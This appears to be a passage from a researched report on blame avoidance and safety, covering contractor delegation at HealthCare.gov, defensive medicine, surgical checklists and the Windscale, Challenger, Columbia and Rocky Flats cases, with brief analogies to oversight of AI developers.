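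The site opened on October 1, 2013, and many people could not use it. Republicans, who had long opposed the law, blamed the Obama administration. According to *How Political Systems Manage Their Policy Controversies* (Hinterleitner, 2020), the president admitted that the site had performed badly and promised swift improvements, but the attacks continued until the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, resigned in April 2014. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the administration and CGI Federal blamed each other and that GAO put most of the blame on CMS.

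The contractor, CGI Federal, faced a modest penalty under its contract. CMS refused to pay about $267,000 in fees, roughly 2 percent of the $12.5 million in fees the company received. It also gave the next stage of the work to another firm, Accenture, in January 2014.

Hiring contractors thus gave the administration someone else to blame but did not protect the president or the secretary. The website was central to the president's best-known domestic law, and the law's opponents had no reason to settle for a software executive's resignation. In this respect, the president and the secretary were like the politicians in Normaltown who managed the streets themselves. Officials who have publicly claimed a project as their own will find it hard to say later that the contractor was responsible for it.

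CMS and its contractors made the site usable for many people within two months. CMS staff and the contractors' employees worked as one team, in what they called a "badgeless" culture. They dropped less important features, measured the site's performance and added backup systems. By the end of the first enrollment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through the federal marketplace.

The timing suggests that punishing the people held responsible did little to repair the site. The main recovery came before Accenture's contract began and several months before the secretary resigned. The cost of Accenture's contract rose from $91 million to more than $175 million by June 2014, while important parts of the system were still missing. Public anger may have helped, though, by making it impossible to ignore problems that had persisted despite 18 written warnings.

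HHS OIG considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical failing, and thought that clear leadership alone might have corrected many of the others. If so, dividing responsibility raised the chance of failure, p, and made it hard to say who had failed. The project also had a fixed deadline, uncertain funding and a legal challenge to the law, so it is unclear how much a single leader would have helped. There is no evidence that CMS divided the work to escape blame. But an official with that aim might have chosen a similar structure, and staff would have had the same trouble finding someone with the authority to act on a warning.

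### From bad streets to rare disasters

None of these experiments tested whether delegation reduces blame for a catastrophe. The closest evidence concerns individual deaths. *Study shows governments escape blame by contracting services such as prisoner transport* (University of Kansas, 2023) describes an experiment in which people read about a prisoner killing either another prisoner or a member of the public during transport. People blamed the government significantly less when a private contractor ran the transport than when the corrections department did. Delegation can therefore protect a government even when someone dies, at least when the death results from a single violent act and the contractor was in charge at the time.

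A disaster that kills many people differs in several ways, first in the size of the penalty. Delegation to an internal unit in Normaltown reduced blame by about 5 percent, from 80.6 to 76.4. James and colleagues argue that even a small reduction could help a politician, because people usually have to be very dissatisfied before they complain or vote in protest. That reasoning suits a local election, which a few hundred voters may decide, but it is less reassuring for a minister whose parliament is demanding a resignation and who will either keep the job or lose it.

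People also know less about the organizations that manage rare hazards. Residents use their streets every day, and James and colleagues doubt that politicians could mislead them for long about who maintains them. Few people could name the operator of a high-security laboratory, so before an accident politicians should find it easier to obscure who is responsible for one. After an accident, people may rely on what politicians and newspapers tell them, or on party loyalty. James and colleagues cite research on Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005. It found that people who learned which parties the officials belonged to tended to blame officials from the party they opposed.

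A large disaster also brings investigators, who can uncover much of what a confusing structure hides. HHS OIG interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents to explain the failure of HealthCare.gov, which killed no one. After a deadly accident, officials would have to expect at least as thorough a search, which would probably turn up any written warnings and the names of the people who received them. Courts may not accept the division of responsibility either. American judges have frequently treated work by private contractors as action by the state, so a government can remain legally responsible even if the public mostly blames the contractor.

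These differences suggest that delegation protects officials best before a disaster, while few people are asking questions, and less well once an investigation has begun. Officials might still find it attractive because most of them will leave office before a rare disaster happens, and in the meantime a contractor or an arm's-length body can take the blame for smaller failures.

The experiments cannot show whether delegation makes a disaster more or less likely, because every participant reads about a failure that has already happened. A minister who looked only at the public's likely reaction could not tell a safe contractor from a dangerous one.

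## Do strict procedures make work safer or only easier to defend?

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so medical researchers can test whether a procedure prevented harm, which the delegation experiments could not do. The results are mixed. US military patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less hospital care, measured by cost, and researchers found no sign that they were worse off. Deaths fell by almost half at eight hospitals that introduced a surgical safety checklist, but did not clearly change when hospitals across a Canadian province introduced one.

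### Four kinds of policy strategy

Officials who use what Hood calls a policy strategy try to avoid blame by changing how they do their work. Farrow, citing Hood's book in *Processes of risk and blame in police organisations*, notes that they often do this when they have nobody left to delegate to. Farrow observed and interviewed staff at a British police force, called Stonecastle in the study, and found two of these strategies throughout the force, protocolization (replacing judgment with set procedures) and herding (deciding as a group). Officials can also leave decisions to individuals or stop doing things that attract blame.

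| Strategy | How it protects officials | How it could lower real risk | How it could raise real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a protocol | They can show that they took every required step | It prevents oversights and uneven judgment | It suits some cases badly, and the paperwork takes time |
| Deciding as a group | Investigators struggle to single out one person | Someone may notice what the others missed | Each member may rely on the others to think it through |
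| Leaving the decision to an individual | The organization can say that the individual chose | The person closest to the case may know most about it | That person may lack time, training or information |
| Declining to act | They make no visible mistake | A harmful activity stops | People who needed help go without it |

Stonecastle's policy on domestic violence is a typical protocol. Officers must consider an arrest, explain their decision fully in writing, and visit at least three houses on each side of the address. Farrow sees this as blame avoidance, because police forces have been heavily criticized for failing to intervene in domestic violence cases. But the rules may also protect victims. The College of Policing, which issues national guidance, considers an officer's unaided opinion the least accurate way to grade risk, and prefers judgment guided by a list of risk factors.

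In what Hood calls the jobsworth strategy, after British slang for a petty rule-follower, officials follow a procedure even when it suits the case badly. Many of the officers Farrow studied took precautions that they knew were unlikely to make the public safer. The precautions did not fully protect the officers either, because an officer who had followed the policy could still face a long misconduct investigation after a bad outcome. The officer would have to prove compliance, without the force having to prove that the policy was any good.

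Strict compliance can even bring blame. After the 2017 London Bridge terrorist attack, parking wardens caused outrage by issuing £130 fines to drivers whose cars had been stranded.

Involving more people in a decision at Stonecastle did not always add knowledge. When officers were unsure whether they could remove a man from a pub under his bail conditions, one of them radioed a sergeant, who didn't know the conditions either, so the call only spread the responsibility.

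In another case, consultation probably helped. A call handler, whom Farrow calls Ruby, took a call from a father who wanted his ten-year-old son arrested for breaking a television. Ruby heard a woman in the background make what sounded like a threat to the child. Ruby raised the call to the highest priority, recorded the reasons, and consulted a senior supervisor after a junior one heard nothing wrong. Officers eventually removed the child from the home. Ruby was worried about both the child and taking the blame, and the same steps addressed both worries. But Ruby followed the case for the rest of the shift and took no other calls.

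An organization can leave a decision to an individual, which Boerbaitz lists among Hood's policy strategies. Call handlers like Ruby, for example, usually assess calls alone. This strategy works well if the individual knows more than anyone else, as a patient may when choosing between two treatments, but badly if the organization passes on the decision and keeps the information or the resources.

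Surgeons can often turn down risky patients. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons then operated on healthier patients, and that sicker heart patients had worse outcomes. Declining a dangerous operation improved a surgeon's published record without treating the patient's heart disease.

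Officials can also limit blame by choosing when a policy's effects appear. Hinterleitner and Sager mention policies whose benefits come early and whose harms come later or are spread across many people. Such a policy makes the harm harder to notice but no smaller.

### When a harmful rule still protects the official

The formula for expected blame shows how far an official's interest can depart from the public's. Let k = d × s × L, the blame an official can expect if harm occurs. Expected blame is then p × k. Suppose a new rule changes the chance of harm from p to p′ and the expected penalty from k to k′. The official is better off whenever

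**p′ × k′ < p × k**, or equivalently **p′/p < k/k′**

If a rule cuts k by 30 percent, then k/k′ is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. An official who cared only about blame would accept that rule even if it raised the chance of harm by up to 43 percent.

The same official might reject a rule that worked. Suppose that requiring a director to approve each dangerous step in person would prevent a fifth of accidents but make the director easier to blame for the rest. If k, the blame the director expects per accident, rose by more than a quarter, the director's total expected blame would go up, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

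Most officials also care about the people they might harm, so the inequality describes only one of their motives. But it explains why a rule's popularity with the people who must follow it is poor evidence that the rule makes anyone safer.

### Secondary risk

In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004), a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, describes the same conflict within organizations. Power begins with auditing, where the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argues that professions, insurers and governments, whose job is to manage primary risks for everyone else, have increasingly turned to managing their own secondary risks.

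Making work safer can conflict with making it easier to defend. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, at sea. Calculations suggested this would do the least environmental harm of any option. But Shell had not persuaded the public, and the plan hurt its reputation and led to a boycott of its filling stations, particularly in Germany, that cost it money.

Power thinks that secondary risk gradually displaces primary risk. An organization writes more detailed procedures and wants records showing that staff followed them. Staff start to worry about being caught breaking the procedures and spend more time on the records, which leaves less time for the hazard. Power (2008) adds in *Organized Uncertainty* that the demand for proof creates new reputational risks, since a missing form can now cause a scandal by itself.

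Defensive work can also make information less useful. According to Power, university references for students became so bland that employers stopped valuing them, and some hired consultants to check applicants instead. The press expected new British money-laundering rules to lead accountants and lawyers to send the authorities many reports, mainly to protect themselves. If they did, investigators might have found it harder to spot the serious ones.

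Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and Power does not measure how much attention staff divert from real hazards. Protecting a reputation can also reduce the primary risk. A restaurant that fears a bad hygiene rating may clean its kitchen because inspectors will look at it. Attention is more likely to shift from hazards to paperwork when outsiders can see the paperwork but not the hazard.

Power argues that each professional has good reason to guard against blame, and that none can safely stop unless others do too. Power therefore recommends that workplaces let staff discuss mistakes without fear of blame, and that the public accept that a reasonable judgment can turn out to be wrong.

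### Doctors whose patients could not sue

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. This is hard to measure because a doctor who orders a scan out of fear usually has a medical reason too. Researchers need to compare similar patients who differ in whether they can sue, but NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) notes that few settings provide them.

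Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found such a setting in the US Military Health System:

| Patient | Could sue over care in a military hospital | Could sue over care in a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | No | Yes |
| Service member's dependent | Yes | Yes |

Simply comparing the two kinds of hospital would mislead, because they may treat different illnesses or work in different ways. Dependents help to correct for this. They can sue in both places, so any difference in their care must come from something other than the right to sue. In simplified form:

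**effect of the right to sue = change in care for service members − change in care for dependents**

Each change here is the difference between civilian and military care. Patients may choose a hospital based on how ill they are, so Frakes and Gruber used closures of military hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care regardless of their preferences.

The researchers found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatients by about 5 percent without measurably worsening their outcomes. Much of the reduction seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. This makes sense if doctors worry about blame, since a test leaves a record that the doctor looked for a problem.

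Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Service members are mostly young and fit, so few die in the hospital, and the study could have missed a small increase in harm. Doctors who were immune from lawsuits could also still be blamed, since a serious mistake could damage a military doctor's career. The full effect of blame may therefore be larger than 5 percent, and it could make patients either safer or less safe.

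If the result is right, fear of lawsuits led doctors to provide extra care that protected them and did little for their patients. But about 95 percent of the spending remained when patients could not sue, so this fear did not explain most hospital care.

### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team stops to go through at three points: before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks for allergies, makes sure any antibiotics have been given in time, and counts the sponges and instruments so that none stays inside the patient.

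*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a checklist at one hospital in each of eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied 101 hospitals for three months before and three months after each adopted a checklist.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
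|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant | Both changes | Neither change |

The Ontario figures are adjusted for differences between patients. The estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of dying to a 3 percent rise, so the figures do not show that the checklist was useless. But a fall by half, like the one in the eight hospitals, is very unlikely for Ontario.

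One explanation is that surgical teams in Ontario did not really use the checklist. The province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and they reported using it in almost every operation. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, doubted those reports in an editorial published with the study, and thought three months was too short for teams to change how they worked. Direct observation elsewhere supports his doubt. Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations in five British hospitals and found that teams attempted the check before the incision in 87 percent of them, but the final check in only 9 percent.

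In the eight-hospital study, by contrast, the work itself clearly changed. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and found that the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent.

Poor use of the checklist is a plausible explanation, but supporters of a procedure could dismiss any disappointing result this way. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure how well teams used the checklist before learning what happened to the patients.

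Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. In the four sites in richer countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, not a statistically significant change. In the four sites in poorer countries, they fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent. But complications fell significantly in both groups, so a better starting point cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies. Urbach and colleagues also counted complications from administrative records, which can miss problems that Haynes and colleagues would have found by following each patient.

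Both studies also lacked a control group and compared hospitals only with their own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part in a safety project, and their staff knew that researchers were counting complications, so staff may have become more careful in ways unrelated to the 19 items. With only eight hospitals, an unusual improvement at one or two could also have changed the average a good deal.

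### Later studies of the checklist

Haugen and colleagues (2015) addressed part of this problem in a randomized trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Surgical departments began using the checklist in random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that change was not statistically significant. The surgical teams necessarily knew when they were using the checklist, so greater care in general could still explain some of the improvement.

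Statewide evidence is less consistent. Haynes and colleagues (2017) studied a voluntary program in South Carolina that helped hospitals adopt the checklist. In the 14 hospitals that completed it, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent over three years, while the state's other hospitals showed no significant change. But hospitals that finish a voluntary program may be better managed than those that don't. Reames and colleagues (2015) compared Michigan hospitals that took part in a checklist-based program with others and found no improvement in complications or deaths.

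De Jager and colleagues (2016) reviewed 25 studies and found the clearest benefits in developing countries. They warned that weak study designs, other changes over time and a preference for publishing positive results could explain much of the apparent improvement.

The Norwegian trial, the strongest of these studies, makes it likely that the checklist reduces complications where teams use it properly. The evidence that it saves lives is weaker, especially in hospitals that are already fairly safe. A government that requires a checklist and counts completed forms has little reason to expect results as good as those of the best trials.

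### A test for protective and defensive rules

A protective rule lowers the real risk, whatever it does for the official. A defensive rule mainly lowers the official's expected blame. The wording often doesn't settle which kind a rule is, as the checklist shows, but one can ask how the rule would prevent harm. For a rule that requires a check:

**p′ = p × (1 − f × q × r) + c**

Here f is the share of the harm that comes from the problem the rule addresses, q is the chance that the check finds the problem, and r is the chance that someone then fixes it or stops the work in time. The last term, c, is any new harm the rule causes, for example by taking staff away from other tasks.

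Suppose a fault causes 40 percent of accidents and a check finds it half the time. If managers act on 90 percent of the findings, the check prevents 18 percent of accidents (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9). If managers are behind schedule and act on only 10 percent, it prevents 2 percent. The inspector and the signed form may be the same in both cases.

Three questions follow from this:

- **Is the rule tied to a known cause of harm?** If not, f is probably close to zero. Giving antibiotics before surgery addresses a known cause of infection. Writing down the reasons for a decision after making it does not directly prevent anything, although it may help others learn from a mistake.
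- **Does anyone check its results?** Officials need to know whether harm fell, as well as whether staff complied. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist, and it took a separate study to find out whether patients did better.
- **Can it stop the work?** A team that finds it has the wrong patient can cancel the operation. If nobody has the authority to act on a finding, r is zero and the check prevents nothing.

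Defensive tests in medicine show why all three questions matter. A scan may pass the first and last, because it can reveal a real disease and lead a doctor to change the treatment. The case against extra scans comes from patient outcomes, since Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm when patients received less care.

The test also has limits. A rule that fails it can still be worth keeping, because good records keep officials honest and help investigators find the cause of an accident. Some rules, like Ruby's consultation, pass the test and also protect officials, which may make people more willing to follow them.

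Checking whether rules work is much harder when disasters are rare. Haynes and colleagues needed thousands of patients to detect a change in a 1.5 percent death rate. A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a severe accident each year has about a 95 percent chance of running for 50 years without one. If better rules halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to about 98 percent, so 50 years without an accident would be almost no evidence that the rules worked.

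Inspectors of such a plant would have to look at more frequent events, such as faults found, failed drills and near misses. They could also count how often checks stopped work and how often managers overruled them. Overruling a check is most tempting when a delay is expensive, as when NASA managers waived limits on shuttle launches. An AI developer would face the same temptation if a safety threshold required it to halt training. If a check has found serious faults for years without ever delaying anything, managers have probably been treating it as a formality.

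## What did blame avoidance do to safety in state nuclear and space programs?

Officials in the four government programs described here kept reports secret, relied on contractors or followed formal reviews, any of which could protect them from blame. Britain withheld a critical report on a reactor fire but still created a nuclear inspectorate. NASA followed its review procedure and launched a shuttle with a fault that its engineers had known about for years. The US government hired companies to run a plutonium plant and promised to cover their liability. When environmental laws were broken at the plant, only a company pleaded guilty. The US Navy's reactor program makes one person responsible for nearly everything and has had no known reactor accidents.

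### The Windscale fire

Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, had two reactors, known as piles, that made plutonium for Britain's atomic bombs. Fans blew air through each graphite core and up a chimney, so anything that burned in the core could escape with the air. Radiation also stored energy in the graphite, and operators released it from time to time by heating the core. During one of these releases, on October 8, 1957, they heated one reactor's core a second time. Two days later they found uranium fuel on fire. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, flooded the core with water despite the risk of an explosion, and the fire went out.

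Radioactive iodine had already spread over nearby farms, and the authorities banned milk from an area of about 500 square kilometers. A 1988 government estimate put eventual cancer deaths at about 100. Later studies of people who grew up in the area have not found an increase in thyroid cancer.

The inquiry was quick and not very independent. Sir William Penney, who led it, also ran the bomb program that used Windscale's plutonium. His team interviewed 37 people and reported on October 26. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the team concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too fast, praised the response to the fire, and strongly criticized the technical and organizational failings behind it. The operators had almost no written instructions for the procedure beyond a memo of fewer than 100 words.

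The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, wanted the government to publish the whole report, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused. The government kept the report even from Christopher Hinton, whose electricity industry was building nuclear power stations. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates, Parliament received what Macmillan called a "less technical version". Macmillan also assured members that the accident had no bearing on the safety of the new power stations.

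Macmillan's introduction to the published version blamed the fire partly on poor instruments and partly on errors of judgment by unnamed operating staff. Reporters tried to identify them, and at least one person they named had been away throughout the crisis. In December, N.Z. Press Association's *Accident at Windscale* relayed a British newspaper story that the scientists blamed for the fire had asked Macmillan to correct "monstrous inaccuracies" in the official account. The historian Lorna Arnold later concluded that the accident had become inevitable before that day, and that the government had unfairly blamed the operators.

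### Why Macmillan withheld the report

American law prevented the United States from sharing most nuclear secrets with its allies, and Macmillan was trying to restore cooperation. In *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, Davies (2017) quotes the radiation researcher Richard Wakeford as saying Macmillan feared that the failings in Penney's report could ruin the negotiations. The fear was reasonable, because the deal needed the consent of Congress. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, from talks with Macmillan the following year, records the American secretary of state explaining the remaining legislative steps. Cooperation resumed in 1958.

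Protecting public confidence was another motive. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) describes a broadcast about the newly opened files. The broadcast reported that Macmillan had ordered a rewrite after warnings that the original would damage trust in the nuclear industry.

Neither motive is quite the same as fear of personal blame, though all three would have led Macmillan to do the same thing. The Atomic Energy Authority had the most to lose from Penney's criticism, yet it wanted to publish his report. If self-protection had been the main reason for the secrecy, the Authority would probably have argued against publication.

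The secrecy may have hidden more about who was at fault than about the fire itself. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the published version accurately summarizes how the fire started. In Hansard (1988), an energy minister claimed that the latest release of files contained nothing about the fire's causes or effects that was not already public. The minister had an interest in saying so, and some of that information may have become public only in the thirty years after the fire. But if the claim is roughly right, the main effect of withholding the report was that readers in 1957 learned more about the operators' mistakes than about the organization that had left them with poor instruments and a very short memo.

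### Safety changes that left out the Authority

Macmillan announced three committees on the day the shortened report appeared, all under the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck. The Authority began strengthening its own safety branch on their advice (Hansard, 1958). In January 1958 an MP asked whether the government would set up an independent inspectorate for all nuclear sites. The minister replied that the Authority should study the committee's report first. Two weeks later the government announced a system of licenses and inspections, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate opened in 1960. Ronald Gausden, who was in charge of the piles when the fire broke out, joined the inspectorate that year and later became Britain's chief nuclear inspector.

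The new law exempted the Authority, where the fire had happened. Lord Mills, the minister responsible, told the House of Lords that the Authority's work was mostly experimental, so inspectors would need to follow it day by day and know as much as its own scientists. He said this would delay the work unless the inspectorate were much larger. Reginald Maudling told the Commons in 1959 that it seemed "rather pointless" to license the people who knew most about the subject. The Authority would instead follow the inspectors' codes "as far as practicable". The 1965 version of the law kept the exemption, and the Authority's existing reactors needed no license for more than twenty years.

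Mills had a point about expertise, and the Authority already had an absolute legal duty to prevent radiation injuries. But the exemption meant that no outside inspector could stop its work. A state AGI program could use the same argument for an exemption, since its staff would probably understand their models better than any inspector.

The danger from the piles themselves ended because the fire had ruined one, the government closed the other soon afterwards, and Britain built no more reactors of that kind. Withholding the report did not prevent any of this. It may have slowed learning elsewhere, especially in Hinton's industry, but there is no good evidence of how much.

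### Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of segments stacked on top of one another, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the fault in the joints back more than eight years before the accident:

| Date | Warning | Response |
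|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A test showed that pressure opened the joint when it should have closed it. A NASA engineer called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" | The contractor, Morton Thiokol, doubted that the problem was serious |
| 1978–79 | Two NASA memos objected to the design, the first warning of "catastrophic failure" | The commission found no reply |
| November 1981 | Hot gas damaged an O-ring on the second shuttle flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
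| December 1982 | NASA accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup | It reclassified the joint as having no backup, and kept flying |
| July 1985 | Engineers found that a main seal had failed on an earlier flight and that the gas had reached the backup | A manager placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

As the damage got worse, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

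NASA also had an elaborate procedure for deciding whether a shuttle was fit to fly. Contractors certified their parts in writing, project managers reviewed the certificates, and the results went up through two more levels to NASA headquarters. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA had followed this procedure before Challenger's last flight. Yet neither Thiokol's certificate nor the several inches of paper from the chain of reviews mentioned the O-rings. The two most senior managers in the chain did not know about the launch restriction or the six waivers. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager who had issued the waivers, testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem and that it was in the review record. The commission checked the record for that flight and found no mention of the problem.

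The evening before Challenger's launch, with a very cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, decided not to tell the program manager above him. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and reversed the advice. NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing, and a Thiokol vice president signed it. The temperature at liftoff on January 28, 1986, was 36°F. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven crew members died.

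The commission faulted both organizations, so the signature did not protect NASA from criticism. Thiokol later gave up $10 million in fees without admitting legal liability. Several Marshall managers retired or moved to other jobs, and nobody was prosecuted. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the most senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. This finding partly excused them, though it also criticized the system that had kept them uninformed.

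NASA then grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters. The joints held on all 110 later flights.

### Columbia

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's large fuel tank, and pieces of it broke off during launch. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but debris hit it from the first flight onward, and the shuttles came home. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which it had usable pictures. Managers gradually came to see the damage as something to repair between flights.

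In January 2003, a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when Columbia returned on February 1, and the crew of seven died.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with it as the foam did. It also criticized the White House and Congress for years of tight budgets. NASA reassigned several managers, stopped using foam on the part of the tank where the piece that hit the wing had broken off, and had later crews inspect their shuttles in orbit. On the next flight, in 2005, the tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle, and NASA grounded the fleet for another year. The shuttles made 22 flights after Columbia without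 losing a crew.

The repair after Challenger had therefore dealt with one fault and left NASA's way of judging faults much as it was.

### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct in the Challenger records. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report had left an impression of "amoral, calculating managers". *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan 1998) describes the theory behind that impression, in which people weigh pros and cons, let self-interest or politics distort their judgment, and knowingly do wrong.

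The records led Vaughan to a different explanation, which the book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) sets out. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes it: nobody at NASA broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. The managers conformed to the norms of their workplace, and those norms had become dangerous. Vaughan calls the process the normalization of deviance. It repeats a sequence of steps:

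1. Engineers see something that the design did not allow for, such as a burned O-ring.
2. They formally recognize it as an increased risk.
3. They study it and find a reason to think there is still enough margin.
4. Managers formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, so the damage becomes part of what everyone expects.

Once people accept one burned O-ring, the next has to be worse to cause alarm. In ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), Vaughan describes how the people working on the joint came to believe the risk was acceptable, and how a "culture of production" in the wider organization reinforced that belief. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds Vaughan's point that knowledge was scattered among separate groups, so top managers could remain ignorant without anyone concealing anything.

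This counts against a simple blame-avoidance reading. A lost shuttle is about the most blameworthy thing that can happen to a launch manager, and managers who expected one would have had every selfish reason to wait. A rough calculation shows why they might not have waited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a launch costs a manager 1 unit of blame for certain and losing a shuttle costs 1,000:

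**expected blame from launching = p × 1,000, against 1 for delaying**

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from management. If a manager would receive 1,000 units of blame for a lost shuttle, the expected blame from launching is 10 units using the engineers' figure, which leads a purely selfish manager to delay, but only 0.01 using management's, so the same manager launches. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68. Fear of blame can only make people careful about dangers they believe in, and managers had come away from the reviews believing that the danger of losing a shuttle was small.

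Vaughan relied partly on interviews with people who had good reason to present their mistakes as honest ones. The Rogers Commission also found that NASA had minimized the joint problem in briefings for management, which is hard to explain by culture alone. A manager could believe a launch was safe and still be glad to have the contractor's signature. Normalization explains why people believed the risk was acceptable, and blame avoidance may help explain why the approvals took the form they did.

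The Columbia accident is the best evidence for Vaughan's account of Challenger. Different managers came to accept a known defect in a different part, much as Challenger's managers had. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015) notes the similarity, and the Columbia board used Vaughan's ideas in its report. If a few self-protective managers had caused the Challenger accident, replacing them should have helped more than it did.

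### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, began making the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons in 1952. Plutonium can catch fire on its own in air, and serious fires broke out there in 1957 and 1969. Drums of contaminated oil also leaked into the soil, and wind carried some of the plutonium off the site.

The government owned the plant and companies operated it, first Dow Chemical and from 1975 Rockwell International. For most of that time the Department of Energy and its predecessors set the safety rules, paid the contractor, pressed it to meet production targets and checked its work, with little outside supervision.

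The contractors also had an indemnity, which is a promise to pay for someone else's liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government agreed to cover claims from the public for harm from a nuclear accident at one of its plants. The law's aims were sensible, since few companies would have accepted an unlimited risk to make bombs for the state, and injured neighbors might otherwise have had to depend on a contractor that could go bankrupt. But it also reduced the penalty a contractor could expect for an accident, the L in the formula for expected blame, without making an accident any less likely. Taking on the cost should have given the government a reason to watch its contractors closely, but at Rocky Flats it also had a competing interest in getting the weapons made.

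On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which the Department of Energy owned, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell sued the department that September, arguing that it could not both fulfill its contract and obey the waste laws, because the department had provided no permanent place to send the waste. The department soon replaced Rockwell with another company.

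Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offenses and paid $18.5 million. The fine was a record for a hazardous-waste case, but GAO found that it was less than Rockwell had earned in bonuses for running the plant. Prosecutors charged no one at the company or in the department. Grand jurors had wanted to indict people from both and protested publicly, and a House subcommittee criticized the settlement. The prosecutors maintained that the evidence did not support charging individuals.

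Neighbors of the plant sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 over the contamination of their land. The companies settled for $375 million in 2016, but the Department of Energy was liable for the bill because it had indemnified them. Taxpayers therefore bore most of the cost, although the contractors took most of the public blame.

In 1988, before the raid, Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, two years after the Chernobyl disaster and amid growing concern about the aging weapons plants. The board's five members can inspect sites, demand documents and send recommendations to the energy secretary, who has to accept or reject them publicly. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Also in 1988, Congress renewed the indemnity but added penalties for contractors that broke nuclear safety rules. It exempted several nonprofit operators from the penalties, including the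 University of California.

One of the board's first concerns was Rocky Flats, where the department disclosed in 1990 that about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the ventilation ducts. The board pressed the department to deal with the danger of an accidental chain reaction and asked for thorough reviews before any restart. Later officials found the board's access inconvenient, and in 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed it. Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal rights.

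The hazard at Rocky Flats shrank a great deal. The department stopped making plutonium cores there in late 1989 and never resumed regular production. In 2005 it finished a cleanup that cost about $7 billion. The raid and the board helped keep the plant closed, but so did the end of the Cold War, which removed much of the need for new weapons. If the government had still badly wanted the cores, it might have repaired the plant and resumed production.

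### Naval Reactors

The Naval Reactors program designs and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982, under both the Navy and the civilian nuclear agency. As he left, a presidential order gave the director an eight-year term and responsibility for reactors from research and design through operation to disposal. Congress later made the order law. The program also trains the operators and sets the standards they must meet.

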